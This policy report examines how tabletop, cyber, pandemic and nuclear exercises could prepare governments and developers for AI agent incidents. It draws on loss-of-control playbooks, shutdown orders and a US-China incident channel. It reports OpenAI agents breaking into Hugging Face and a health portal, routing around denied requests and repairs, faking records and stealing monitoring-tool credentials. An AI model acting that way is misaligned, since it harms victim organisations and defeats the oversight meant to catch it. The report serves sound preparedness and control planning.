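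CISA's directives may be the most practical of the US powers. In early 2024, CISA told federal agencies to disconnect a widely used remote-access product within 48 hours because hackers were exploiting it. CISA could presumably order them to disconnect one developer's agents too. Such an order would protect federal agencies but not a company like Hugging Face.

Nobody needed an order in July because OpenAI shut down its own models, and a phone call from a trusted official would have been faster than using any power in the table. Orders matter more when a developer can't be reached, disagrees about the danger or doesn't believe its model is responsible. OpenAI did not know of its role until July 20, so if an official had called on July 14, the company might have sincerely denied involvement.

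An official who could not persuade the developer to shut a model down might turn to the data center. But the model may run in several places at once, and a cloud provider may not know which of its thousands of machines host it. Cutting the electricity would not stop the model immediately, since data centers have backup generators. An order would have to name particular accounts or machines. The developer probably has the only complete list of these, and no such list exists for a model that anyone can download.

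An exercise could test for these problems by making players write the order. One team would have 45 minutes to draft a one-page order stating who must stop what, by when, and under which law. A second team, playing the cloud provider, would then try to carry it out as written. If the order covered "all systems running the model", the provider would have to ask how to recognize them.

Members of Congress should take part in these exercises, because they could legislate any authority that turns out to be missing. Some already do. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a tabletop exercise in which representatives weighed responses to simulated Chinese attacks on US infrastructure. Organizers could run such an exercise again with the same damage, but caused by an American company's AI agent. Sanctions and military threats would no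 longer make sense, and the lawmakers would see how few options remained.

### Published plans for loss of control

Researchers have begun to plan for loss of control, where officials might need much stronger measures than in July. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani and colleagues, RAND, July 2025) proposes a preparedness framework. Gruetzemacher describes its emphasis as organizational readiness and coordination among the many parties involved. Existing exercises rehearse this part of the problem best.

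*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, grades incidents by severity and persistence. The lowest grade is a deviation, in which a system does something unwanted but the harm is limited. The next is bounded loss of control, which people could still end, and the highest is strict loss of control, which they could not. Adding persistence to the US score would be useful because it separates an agent that someone has switched off from one that keeps coming back. The July break-in would probably count as a deviation, though nobody could have been sure of that on July 16.

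Gruetzemacher considers the playbook the most thorough and specific plan so far and builds on its idea of a taxonomy. He sorts incidents into three classes, each with separate responses for adversarial incidents, in which an AI system works against its operators, and accidental ones, in which no system intends to escape control.

| Class | How far the response goes | Adversarial | Accidental |
|---|---|---|---|
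| 0 | At most a single data center | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems | Automatic kill switches, checkpoints where a person must approve |
| 1 | Restrictions on critical infrastructure | Shutting down networks, denying access to computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks |
| 2 | Widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure | Cutting power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

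In one of his examples of a Class 0 incident, an agent creates malware that exploits many unknown software flaws and spreads it over global networks before its developer detects and stops the effort. The damage could be large, but the response would stay in Class 0 because nobody had to restrict critical infrastructure. He also expects a sudden jump from Class 0 to Class 1, because agents that have spread beyond one data center have probably spread to many. Officials are therefore unlikely to face a gradual escalation, and an exercise that raises the pressure a little every hour would mislead players.

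The classes are hard to use for grading an incident, because Gruetzemacher defines each one by the response it merits. Class 1, for example, covers incidents serious enough to justify significant restrictions on critical infrastructure. The definition therefore can't help a player decide whether to impose those restrictions.

His threshold for moving to a higher class gives more guidance. Ideally, he writes, officials would move up when damage from the incident exceeds roughly the damage that stronger containment would cause. But officials should compare the cost of containment with the harm they expect it to prevent, not with the damage already done. Suppose shutting down a group of data centers would cost $500 million. One incident has caused $600 million in damage and has ended. Another has caused $50 million, but the total doubles every day and would reach $800 million in four days. Under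 a rule based on damage so far, officials would shut down the data centers for the first incident, where it would achieve nothing, and not for the second, where it would prevent up to $750 million in damage.

Gruetzemacher wants each step up the adversarial ladder to need approval from a higher level of government, with Class 2 needing the highest. He also considers a default rule for when nobody can reach the people in charge of infrastructure. He does not specify which officials would decide or under which laws. He acknowledges that the boundaries between classes are unclear, that he does not explain how responders would tell an accidental incident from an adversarial one, and that an incident that crosses borders would need international cooperation.

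Exercises have tested only parts of these plans. In RAND's Robot Insurgency, players discussed measures ranging from Class 0 to electromagnetic pulse weapons, which Gruetzemacher places in Class 2, but they did not have to draft an order or hear from a utility that would carry it out. Participants in Quantum Dawn VIII practiced disconnecting a company and deciding when to reconnect it, but the cause was ransomware. No exercise seems to have required players to use Gruetzemacher's classes or the playbook's grades, or to confirm that an AI system was gone before relaxing containment.

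A tabletop exercise could start with grading the incident, since all the plans depend on that step. Planners would give players an incident that fits two classes equally well, have half of them argue for each class, and then introduce a new fact, such as a second data center showing the same activity. Evaluators would record which facts changed anyone's mind, since those facts are good candidates for a grading form.

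### CI Fortify and the cost of a shutdown

Officials will hesitate to order a shutdown if they don't know what it would do to hospitals, food supplies and water. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to take drastic steps when they know society can cope with the consequences. He therefore sees preparing for shutdowns as a way to reduce the danger from AI.

CISA's CI Fortify initiative, which began in May 2026, does some of this work for other reasons. It helps operators of critical infrastructure prepare for major cyber disruptions and put their most essential services first. CISA started it as a discussion with its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand). On October 13, acting CISA director Nick Andersen said that the initiative's tabletop program on isolation and recovery was "getting ready to launch", but MeriTalk notes that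 he gave no date, so nobody can yet judge how well the exercises work.

Andersen wants each organization to identify its most important systems and the minimum level of operations it must maintain. For an AI agent incident, the organization should also list which of those operations depend on an agent and whose model the agent runs on. Suppose a water utility uses an agent to schedule its pumps. Without the agent, staff can run the pumps by hand, but this takes eight operators per shift, and the utility has enough trained people for only two days. An official considering a nationwide shutdown of the agent needs to know how long each utility that uses it can operate without it.

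Participants in a tabletop exercise can estimate those two days, but they may be too optimistic, so the utility would also need a drill in which staff switch the agent off for one night shift and run the pumps themselves.

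## Whether exercises improve the response to real incidents

A utility whose staff run the pumps by hand for one night learns that they could do it that night, but not whether the practice will help them in a real incident a year later.

Four kinds of evidence can help show whether exercises improve the response to real incidents. The weakest is what participants say about an exercise. Scores from the exercise are better, but they only measure how well participants performed in the exercise itself. Changes made afterwards show that an organization acted on what it learned, but not that the changes work. Performance in a real incident would be the best evidence, but serious incidents are rare, and nobody can observe how the same organization would have performed without the exercise.

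### What participants say

The Department of Homeland Security's *Cyber Storm V After Action Report* (2016) reports that 96 percent of questionnaire respondents said taking part in the March 2016 exercise would help them deal with a cyber incident. In 2018 the figure was 98 percent, according to CISA's *Cyber Storm VI*.

These percentages are nearly useless for judging the exercises. Respondents were predicting their own future performance, and many had just spent three days in an exercise that their colleagues had helped plan for over a year. When almost everyone agrees, the answers also can't distinguish a good exercise from a poor one.

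Responses to a narrower question in 2016 were less favorable. Only 53 percent of respondents said the government's cyber coordination center had been at all effective during the simulated attack. Organizers who want to learn from a questionnaire should ask more questions like this one, about things that happened and might have gone badly.

### What scores can predict

Borchers and colleagues' study of student tabletop exercises is more rigorous than a questionnaire. The exercise software logged every action and email. In late 2024, 36 Czech university students in 13 teams played four exercises over several weeks, and 11 more teams, including one of educators, played a fifth at an event in Estonia. One team declined to take part in the research. Each exercise had up to 18 tasks.

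Besides testing the effect of matching emails to tasks, the researchers tried to predict which tasks a team would complete. They trained a statistical model on most of the teams and tested it on the rest. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that it ranks a completed task above an uncompleted one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Predictions based on the level of thinking in a team's emails scored 0.54, barely better than guessing. Predictions based on the text of its emails and messages scored 0.73, as did those based on simple activity records, such as the number of actions and the time since the last task. Combining text and activity records raised the score to 0.80.

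An instructor could use such a model to spot a team that is about to fail, but not to advise the team. Most of the strongest predictors were numbers that software computed from the text of the emails, and they have no plain meaning. The study was also correlational, so it can't show that writing different emails would have helped.

The same Czech students played four times. Comparing their early exercises with their late ones might have hinted at whether practice helps, but the researchers compared completed tasks with missed ones. They leave before-and-after tests of learning to future work. The study also did not test whether students who scored well would respond well to a real attack.

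Cyberbit (2026), a company that sells live-fire exercises, announced that 13 of 18 security teams detected attacks faster in later rounds than in earlier rounds of matched difficulty. If practice made no difference and each team was equally likely to get faster or slower, 13 or more would still get faster about 5 percent of the time. This would be modest evidence even from a neutral source. Teams that saw no progress may also have stopped exercising, which would leave the successful ones in the sample, and some of the gain may come from knowing the platform.

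Cyberbit also concedes, against its own interest, that many attempts at a hard scenario do not by themselves demonstrate progress. Its timing figures may be more useful to exercise planners. The median time to detect an attack was 62 minutes, and the median time from detection to a first response was another 71 minutes, so evaluators who stop timing at detection would miss the longer delay.

### The findings that keep coming back

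Cyber Storm has run long enough to show whether the same problems recur. The table compares five of its nine exercises. The 2006 entry relies on Route Fifty's *Cyber Storm exercise challenged coordination, communications*, a news article about the official report, and the 2022 entry relies on CISA's *Cyber Storm VIII* (2022).

| Year | Seeing the whole attack | Sharing information | The national coordination group |
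|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Organizations treated most incidents as separate | Classified material made coordination harder | Companies needed better access to it |
| 2016 | Players struggled to fit the pieces together | Organizations waited for complete information | It met, but discussed few actions |
| 2018 | Players missed similarities between attacks on similar companies | Intelligence agencies released useful context faster | It never fully formed |
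| 2022 | Players were often unaware of the incident's scope | Declassifying information in time was still difficult | It formed in response to events in the scenario |
| 2024 | Some organizations had not found a cloud incident by the end | Choosing a sharing label took too long | Time ran out before it was fully at work |

From the first exercise to at least the eighth, participants have failed to see the whole attack. In 2016, some departments shared information internally but not with other departments, which then acted without coordination. In 2022, companies whose office networks and industrial equipment were both under attack often managed the attacks as two incidents, because their procedures called for it. Players that year filled some gaps in their knowledge by reading the simulated social media.

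Participants may be learning from the exercises even though the same mistakes recur. Each exercise includes beginners. Health care and retail joined in 2016, car makers and other manufacturers in 2018, and water utilities in 2022, so some players were making these mistakes for the first time. The planners also write a new and difficult scenario each time, which could hide improvement. CISA could separate these explanations by comparing newcomers with returning organizations in the same exercise. This would have been possible in 2022, when a record number of organizations returned.

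If the returning organizations do no better, the cause is probably the way they divide up the work. An observer in 2016 noticed that many players were "heads-down", trying to isolate their own problem without realizing how serious the wider crisis was. Someone fighting an intruder on their own network has little time to share information with others, even if they have attended many exercises.

Few problems clearly disappeared. In 2006 the volume of information limited what the government's computer emergency team could do with it. By 2016 players accepted the coordination center as the place to send reports, but it still had little capacity to do the analysis they wanted in return. The clearest improvement came in 2022, when CISA, the FBI and the NSA wrote a joint advisory with agencies from four allied countries during the exercise, the first time this had happened in a Cyber Storm exercise.

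### The habit of blocking

Cyber Storm V also exposed a problem with the normal response of blocking suspicious internet addresses. Its planners wrote malicious software that disabled infected machines when players blocked the addresses behind the attack. Many players blocked them and made their own situation worse. Automatic sharing could have spread the damage, because other organizations might have blocked the same addresses as soon as they received them.

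This is evidence that an exercise can reveal a weakness that isn't apparent in a written plan. It also suggests that an exercise that always rewards the quickest block may strengthen a habit that is sometimes harmful. In the Medicare case, the OpenAI agent responded to a denied request by finding a way around it. Organizers of AI agent exercises should include at least one scenario in which the obvious block leads the agent to take a more harmful route.

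### What changed afterwards

CISA argues that the value of Cyber Storm lies in the lessons and the actions taken to address them, not in running the exercise successfully. By that standard, the history of the National Cyber Incident Response Plan is discouraging.

Players in 2010 judged the interim national plan sound but wanted clearer roles and procedures. In March 2016 DHS still had no current, signed plan to test, and the government issued a new one that December. In 2018 many companies wondered whether anyone would contact them in a crisis, because the new plan had dropped the direct way of including them in the coordination group. In 2022 companies pointed out that the plan was older than CISA, and states said it lacked detail about the help they could expect. CISA's 2024 draft update still seems unfinished.

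The exercises kept exposing faults in the plan, and the government was slow to fix them. Congress had ordered regular updates a few months before the 2022 exercise, so even that correction can't be credited to the exercise alone.

Claims that exercises led to smaller changes are easier to believe. One organization used the 2016 exercise to update its response plan, and another decided to hold communications exercises to simplify its internal procedures. In 2018 two states practiced responding to attacks on their election systems, then added backup ways of reporting results. These changes needed the agreement of one organization, or of a state and its counties. An AI developer could change its shutdown procedure after an exercise just as easily, but a new duty to warn victims would need a law.

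### SolarWinds and other real crises

In December 2020, investigators discovered that hackers had hidden a backdoor in updates to network software from SolarWinds. The US government formed a Unified Coordination Group within days. Such a group never fully formed in the 2018 exercise, partly because a real incident was occupying the people involved.

The 2018 exercise may still have helped, since it prompted agencies to start working out who should be in the group. CISA reports that a group formed "organically" for the first time in the 2022 exercise, but that was after SolarWinds, so the officials may have performed better because they had already handled a real incident. To settle this, someone would have to ask the people who ran the 2020 response whom they called first and where they had met.

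SolarWinds had been sending out infected updates since March 2020, so many organizations already had the backdoor when more than 2,000 people took part in Cyber Storm that August. Participants rehearsed their response to a simulated attack, and the exercise did not reveal the real intrusion under way on some of the country's most important networks.

The joint advisory of 2022 has a similar history. In December 2021, three months before the exercise, cyber agencies from the same five countries had already issued a real joint advisory about a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software. A month after the exercise, the Energy Department, CISA, the NSA and the FBI issued a real warning about hackers who could take control of industrial equipment, a threat close to the exercise scenario. The exercise probably gave the agencies more practice at something they could already do.

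### Two organizations that did not know the date

CISA's red-team assessments come closer to measuring a real response than any announced exercise. When an organization requests one, CISA's specialists attack the organization's real network. A few people in the organization know about the test, but the defenders don't.

In August 2026, CISA published the results of two such tests. It ran them at the same time with nearly identical methods, according to *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), a summary by WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing center.

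At a government organization, the attackers sent deceptive emails from an internal address, gained control of several workstations, and moved on to sensitive business systems and cloud accounts without anyone noticing. According to CISA in Starks (2026), *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, the attackers read the security staff's email and watched alerts about the attack go unanswered. Staff had missed the alerts among thousands of false alarms. They were also unsure who had the authority to act. They closed one alert as a false alarm because they couldn't tell who owned the server, according to IT Pro's *The perfect SOC*.

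In a test at a water utility, three employees clicked on a malicious link. The security team isolated their computers in 2, 10 and 20 minutes. To continue the test, insiders had to give the attackers a computer with the access they would have had if they hadn't been caught. The attackers then reached business systems and the cloud, and the defenders caught them again at a machine that restricted access to the industrial controls.

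In both tests the attackers still eventually gained full control of the network, and at the utility they could reach every employee's cloud email. Neither organization had a process for revoking stolen login tokens, the same kind of credential the agents used against Hugging Face in July.

Earlier assessments resemble the government organization's result more than the utility's. CISA (2023) reported that one organization with a mature security program never detected the attackers, even when the attackers tried to provoke a response. CISA (2024) reported that bureaucratic procedures and scattered teams hindered the defenders at a federal agency. Those defenders also had trouble spotting other methods because they looked mainly for known signs of attack.

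An exercise with a known date would probably have missed most of this. A tabletop exercise could have revealed the confusion about authority, but only if the facilitator had asked who may disconnect a server that nobody seems to own.

The two assessments do not show that exercises helped the utility. WaterISAC credits the utility's success to knowing what normal activity looked like and letting defenders act quickly. Exercises might help defenders act quickly, but nothing published about the tests shows how often either organization had rehearsed.

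### A fairer test

Researchers could use such assessments to test whether exercises work. They would randomly pick half of the organizations that have asked for an assessment to hold a tabletop exercise first, and six months later compare how many in each group notice the attack.

Such a trial would need a fairly large sample. Even if the exercise had a very large effect, raising the share of organizations that notice the attackers from 30 to 60 percent, the trial would need about 42 organizations in each group to have an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. Detecting a more plausible effect would take several hundred. CISA has published few assessments since 2023, and in 2025 it lost contractors who worked on its red team, though it denied laying off the team itself. A large company with many subsidiaries, or a government with many agencies, could run a smaller version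 on its own.

### Relying on exercises anyway

Exercises are worth holding even without proof that they make people better responders, because they reveal faults in an organization's preparations. If a player dials an AI developer's emergency number and nobody answers, for example, the organization can fix the problem right away. The evidence that exercises find such faults is strong, since observers watch them happen. It is still unclear whether the players will react better next time.

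That is enough to justify a small exercise. Suppose a tabletop takes 100 hours of staff time at $100 an hour, or $10,000. If the company has a 5 percent chance each year of an AI agent incident that would cost it $2 million, its expected loss is $100,000 a year. The exercise pays for itself within a year if it reduces that loss by a tenth, which correcting one fault could plausibly do.

If all 2,200 participants in Cyber Storm IX had played for three full working days, their time would have cost about $5.3 million at the same rate. Some played less than that, but the figure excludes 16 months of planning. A national exercise is worth this cost only if it reveals problems that a 12-person exercise can't, such as the failure to connect similar attacks on different companies.

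That failure is the most worrying one for AI agent incidents, because OpenAI and Hugging Face repeated it in July. It has persisted through so many Cyber Storm exercises that another exercise is unlikely to fix it. Fixing it would probably take a person or an office whose regular job is to compare reports from different companies, and who is not also defending a network. Exercises could then test whether that arrangement works.

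Evidence from ordinary cyberattacks may also not transfer to AI agent incidents. A team that gets faster at spotting ransomware through practice will meet it many times in roughly the same form, but the next AI agent incident may involve a model that behaves differently from the last one.

If an AI developer tells a regulator that it has held a tabletop exercise, the regulator therefore learns only that some of the developer's staff discussed the problem. The regulator should ask which faults the exercise revealed, when the developer fixed each one, and how it retested the fix. The regulator should also ask how long staff took to notice the last unannounced test. Without such a test, it can't tell whether the developer would respond like the water utility or like the organization that closed the alert.

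## What pandemic and nuclear exercises still do better

Cyber exercises seem like the natural way to rehearse AI agent incidents because both kinds of incident involve an opponent that reacts, events that move at machine speed, and private companies that own the systems and employ the people who understand them. Planning for loss of control over AI already borrows from cybersecurity. Gruetzemacher notes that the usual steps for managing a loss-of-control incident, from detection to recovery, closely match NIST's guide to handling computer break-ins.

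Governments also rehearse for pandemics and nuclear war. Those exercises share some features with cyber exercises, but they also cover problems that the cyber ones mostly leave out, such as shortages and irreversible decisions.

### Crimson Contagion and Ivy League

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion, a functional exercise about a new strain of bird flu, from August 13 to 16, 2019. According to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals took part. The scenario started 47 days after the first US case, when the government had already declared an emergency and forecasts put the US death toll at 586,000.

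From March 1 to 5, 1982, the United States rehearsed a nuclear war with the Soviet Union in an exercise called Ivy League. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* describes it from declassified documents, though the full scenario remains secret. In the exercise, a surprise attack on Washington killed the president, played by former secretary of state William Rogers. Former CIA director Richard Helms played the vice president. The US simulated retaliation while linked exercises tested whether the government could keep a legitimate chain of command.

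| Feature | Cyber | Pandemic | Nuclear command | Closest to an AI agent incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the opponent react? | Yes with a live red team, no with a script | No, a virus can mutate but doesn't watch the responders | Yes, a rival government chooses its next move | Cyber with a live red team, because agents try another route when someone blocks the first |
| How fast do events move? | Hours to days | Weeks to months | Minutes, after days of rising tension | Cyber for a break-in, pandemic for the weeks before anyone notices |
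| Who owns the systems and has the expertise? | Mostly companies | Hospitals and manufacturers own much of what is needed, but the government has its own scientists | The government | Cyber, because the developer knows the model best |
| Can anyone stop or undo the harm? | Often, except for stolen data | People can slow the spread but not undo deaths | Almost never | Cyber so far, pandemic or nuclear for loss of control |
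| How clear is the evidence? | The damage is often visible before the culprit is | The cause is soon known, the extent is not | A warning may be false, with minutes to check it | Cyber for tracing an agent, nuclear for deciding on a drastic step |

### Testing the case for cyber exercises

Locked Shields has an opponent that reacts, which is a good reason to prefer it, but Cyber Storm's attackers follow a script. Pandemic planners can safely work out much of their scenario in advance. IEM's *Pandemic Data for HHS's Crimson Contagion Exercise* describes the invented case data that the contractor supplied for players to analyze. A flu virus would not have changed its behavior because somebody had read the data. By contrast, OpenAI's agents got around the repair to Artifactory in July, so invented data about them would have gone out of date as soon as players did something useful.

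Machine speed is a weaker reason to use cyber exercises as the template. Cyber incidents can unfold that fast, but the exercises mostly don't, since Cyber Storm lasts three days and most tabletops pause simulated time. Nuclear planners have worked with very short deadlines for much longer than cyber planners have, because a missile launched from the Soviet Union would have reached the US in about half an hour.

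Private ownership is the most convincing of the three reasons, but it also applies to pandemics. Besides the hospitals, more than 100 private health-sector partners took part in Crimson Contagion. However, HHS can ask its own scientists about a virus, while a government facing a misbehaving AI agent may depend on the developer's account of it.

### Shortages and public cooperation

Crimson Contagion rehearsed four days of a pandemic response, though such exercises are often said to rehearse months. Its planners chose days from the middle, so players could skip the first alarm and deal with exhausted supplies, tired staff and unclear leadership. An AI exercise could similarly open on day 47 of an incident, when agents are active at hundreds of companies and the developer's first two fixes have failed.

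The plans put HHS in charge of the federal response, but it had no way to give tasks to other departments or pay them for their help. On the first day HHS sent the White House a briefing for senior leaders. On the second day FEMA sent its own, with some different information, and officials did not know which to use. A response to an AI agent incident would probably also have an unfamiliar agency in charge, and the developer might send the White House its own account as well.

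Some of this confusion came from the format. HHS concedes that by day 47 of a real pandemic, officials would probably have sorted out the purpose of each conference call, and leaders might get a briefing only every 72 hours or once a week. A compressed exercise makes officials look more overwhelmed by paperwork than they would be, and it can't show how they would cope with fatigue.

The findings on shortages are more useful. HHS found that the US could not make enough masks, needles or vaccines, and that other countries would buy up supplies while the US waited for money. HHS put the immediate funding need at more than $10 billion. States also asked why the federal government had refused some of their requests.

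An AI agent incident could cause shortages too. If a developer shuts down a model that thousands of companies use, those companies will all look for a replacement at once, and other developers may not have enough computing power to serve them. Somebody would then have to decide whether a hospital's scheduling system comes before a bank's fraud checks. The US government already had a published order of priority for vaccines, and during Crimson Contagion officials began working out the minimum staff each critical sector needs so that they could rank its workers properly. Officials could draw up a similar list for AI services, starting with the organizations that can't go back to manual work.

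Pandemic response also depends on what ordinary people agree to do. Suppose each copy of an agent that spreads by itself makes R new copies before someone removes it, and owners have installed a fix on a share c of the vulnerable machines. If the copies choose their targets at random, each now makes R(1 − c) new copies. The outbreak shrinks when

R(1 − c) < 1, or c > 1 − 1/R.

If each infected machine would infect three others on average (R = 3), two-thirds of machines need the fix to stop the spread. At R = 10, 90 percent need it. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how many people must be immune. For AI agents these figures are minimums, because an agent that can recognize unprotected machines will target them.

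A government can order its own departments to install the fix, but it has to persuade most small businesses. Players could write the public announcement, and the control cell could reply that only 40 percent of owners have complied. Crimson Contagion came close to this problem with school closures, where states acted at different times and confused one another. But no families actually had to keep children at home, so the exercise showed how well officials coordinated but revealed little about whether the public would have complied.

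None of the 2026 incidents involved agents that spread on their own from one organization to another, so the pandemic model is mostly preparation for something worse. It also has fewer advocates in AI policy than the other two models. Gruetzemacher comes closest to advocating it, although he does not propose pandemic exercises. He recommends preparing for a shutdown, for example by securing food and medicine, and Crimson Contagion is a better model for rehearsing those preparations than Cyber Storm or Locked Shields.

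### Decisions that nobody can take back

The most practical benefit of Ivy League, a 1982 nuclear exercise, may have been the briefing that preceded it. Reagan's aides thought he knew too little about the nuclear war plans to follow the exercise, so they arranged a full briefing for February 26, three days before it began. A head of government is unlikely to spend an afternoon learning what happens when a country's data centers go offline, but a scheduled exercise gives the staff a reason to insist on it.

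The briefing also covered choices that the president did not really have. Earlier presidential directives had said that a president could spare certain targets, such as capital cities, and could choose whether to launch while enemy missiles were still in the air. According to the National Security Archive, military planners had dropped the option to spare targets, and launching under attack had become virtually automatic. Secrecy had kept civilian leaders from noticing these changes.

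An official dealing with an AI agent could be misled in the same way. The response plan may list "disconnect the affected agents" as an option when the only procedure the technicians have tried shuts down the whole service. Exercise planners can check for this by having officials choose each option in turn and asking the people who would carry it out how they would do it.

The Department of Defense's *Memorandum for the President* (1982) said that the Ivy League nuclear exercise would be more realistic if White House staff played from their actual locations. A stand-in played the president, however, so the exercise could test how an order would be relayed but not which order Reagan would give. Before he took office, his advisers had wondered whether he would retaliate at all. In AI exercises, a stand-in is good enough for checking phone numbers and legal powers, but a minister who might have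 to cut power to a region should play their own role at least once.

Extreme scenarios can also lead planners to ask too much of a few people. A CIA official who reviewed the linked exercise on presidential succession called it "a hodgepodge of both realistic and implausible play" and doubted that some 30 people could manage a world war and a nation. An AI exercise that begins with a global takeover would be open to the same criticism.

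Still, planners can learn from playing a plan through to its end. In the 1983 war game Proud Prophet, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff followed the existing strategy as a crisis escalated. According to the political scientist Paul Bracken, the simulated nuclear war that followed killed half a billion people in the first exchanges. He argues that this made the Reagan administration more cautious, though the report on the game remains mostly secret and nobody knows whether Weinberger ever briefed Reagan on it. Planners could test the strongest measures against AI systems the same way. Players would order a nationwide power cut, and the next session would begin three weeks later in the scenario, with reports on food and hospitals.

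Nuclear exercises also have a long history with false alarms, and one exercise caused a false alarm itself. On November 9, 1979, data from a training scenario got into the live US missile warning system, and screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the raw satellite and radar data, found no missiles and ended the alert within minutes. Officials should likewise want evidence from a source that an AI agent could not have altered before they take a drastic step against it, since some of OpenAI's agents faked records and others stole credentials for the company's monitoring tool.

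Exercises can frighten a rival, too. NATO's Able Archer exercise of November 1983 rehearsed the command procedures for nuclear war while Soviet intelligence was already looking for signs of a surprise attack. The Week's *Did the world almost end in 1983?* reports that the movement of more than 10,000 US troops to Europe alarmed the Soviets. Historians disagree about how dangerous the moment was. If the US rehearsed cutting foreign data centers off from the internet, China could mistake the exercise for a real attack, so it would be sensible to tell Beijing first.

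### The channel between Washington and Beijing

After a summit in September 2026, the US and China announced that they would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) contains both statements. The Chinese text refers to "AI incidents", while the American text refers to "SI incidents", short for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI.

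The obvious model is the hotline that Washington and Moscow created in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. During that crisis, the Soviet ambassador had to give urgent messages to a telegraph runner and hope he went straight to the office. In Lawfare, Christian Ruhl draws on this history to argue that the US and China should build a hotline before they have an AI crisis of their own. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) traces the idea to a US working paper from December 1962 on the risk of war through accident, miscalculation or failed communication. The same three dangers arise when an AI agent breaks into a foreign government's network.

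Koh's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* draws on a less dramatic precedent, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. Regular meetings would help with small incidents, which are far more common, and the officials would already know each other when a large incident happened.

The two governments have said little about how their AI channel will work. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the channel would let each side alert the other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, no public document specified who would staff it or what counted as serious. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher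 LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes experts who suggest different thresholds for a call. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, expects one trigger to be an agent gaining unauthorized access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent had entered a Chinese health portal the way OpenAI's agent entered Australia's, the incident would have met Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

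Under either threshold, Washington can report only what it knows. Triolo points out that both governments would first need to make their AI companies report serious incidents. In the Medicare case, OpenAI itself did not find the breach for almost three months, so even a perfect hotline would have carried no warning that summer.

The two governments could test the channel with a small tabletop exercise. The Chinese team sees an intrusion into a hospital network from American addresses. The American team hears from a developer who is moderately confident that one of its agents has gone astray. The Americans write a message, and the Chinese decide whether to believe it. Brookings' Melanie Sisson says that leaders should hear quickly about anything that touches nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. A second version could therefore add a military network and measure how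 long the news takes to reach leaders.

In a third version, the other side would not answer the call. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US shot down a Chinese balloon. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. Players therefore need a plan for handling an incident without the other side's help.

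Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should be involved in any major military action (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The 1982 briefing suggests that human involvement could mean little in practice, since a president was also involved in a launch that had become virtually automatic. In an exercise, an officer could be given two minutes to approve an AI system's recommendation and then be asked what they had checked.

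### Exercises that a regulator grades

Participants in Cyber Storm volunteer and face no penalty for performing poorly. US nuclear power plants, by contrast, must rehearse emergencies with the surrounding states and counties under federal rules adopted after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Every two years, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) evaluates each plant's staff and FEMA evaluates the local officials. If the NRC finds the preparations inadequate and nobody corrects them within four months, it must decide whether the reactor should shut down.

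Nuclear exercises suit AI developers better than the other templates do in one respect. In both cases, one company owns the dangerous machine and understands it best, while many of the people it could harm are outsiders. Nuclear plant operators must therefore warn state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency. OpenAI had no comparable duty to warn Hugging Face.

Between exercises, the NRC also tracks how often plant staff classify an emergency, notify the authorities and recommend protective measures both correctly and on time. It increases its oversight if the share falls below 90 percent. A regulator could likewise track how often an AI developer's staff recognize an agent incident and reach the right person at the victim's company, and increase its oversight if they fail too often.

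Nuclear plants must vary their exercise scenarios over an eight-year cycle, and at least one must involve little or no release of radiation. This keeps staff from assuming that every exercise ends in an evacuation. AI exercises need the same variety, because players who always face a rogue agent will come to suspect one whenever a log looks strange.

Copying this system for AI agents would take more than a new rule. A reactor has instruments with agreed danger levels, and the people most at risk live nearby, while an AI agent could harm almost anyone online. The NRC employs many engineers who understand reactors, but few governments have as many experts on frontier AI models. Power-plant staff also usually know the exercise date, so a good grade doesn't prove that they would notice a problem they weren't expecting. The rules may also change, because a 2025 executive order requires the NRC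 to revise its regulations.

### Which exercise for which incident

Cyber exercises are the better guide to the incidents seen so far, in which a developer's agents break into a few organizations and the developer can switch them off. Responders have to find the intruder, preserve evidence and cut connections, and cyber exercises already teach much of this. Nuclear power-plant exercises better prepare the developer's own staff for the earlier stage, when they have to classify a warning and decide whom to tell.

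Pandemic exercises suit incidents that no single company can end. The clearest example is a publicly downloadable model that keeps running on thousands of privately owned machines. Pandemic exercises would also suit the gradual failure of an AI service that hospitals and shops rely on, even if no agent attacked anyone, because the main problems would be a shortage of replacements and limited public patience.

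Nuclear command exercises are the better guide when a decision would itself do great damage or when a rival state might misread events. Gruetzemacher also uses nuclear precedents, modeling his automatic stops partly on reactor shutdowns, and he thinks governments could introduce these stops now with little political difficulty. His escalating response to a hostile AI system draws on crisis doctrine, but escalation is partly a signal to an opponent who wants to survive and can negotiate, and nobody knows whether an AI system would respond to such signals.

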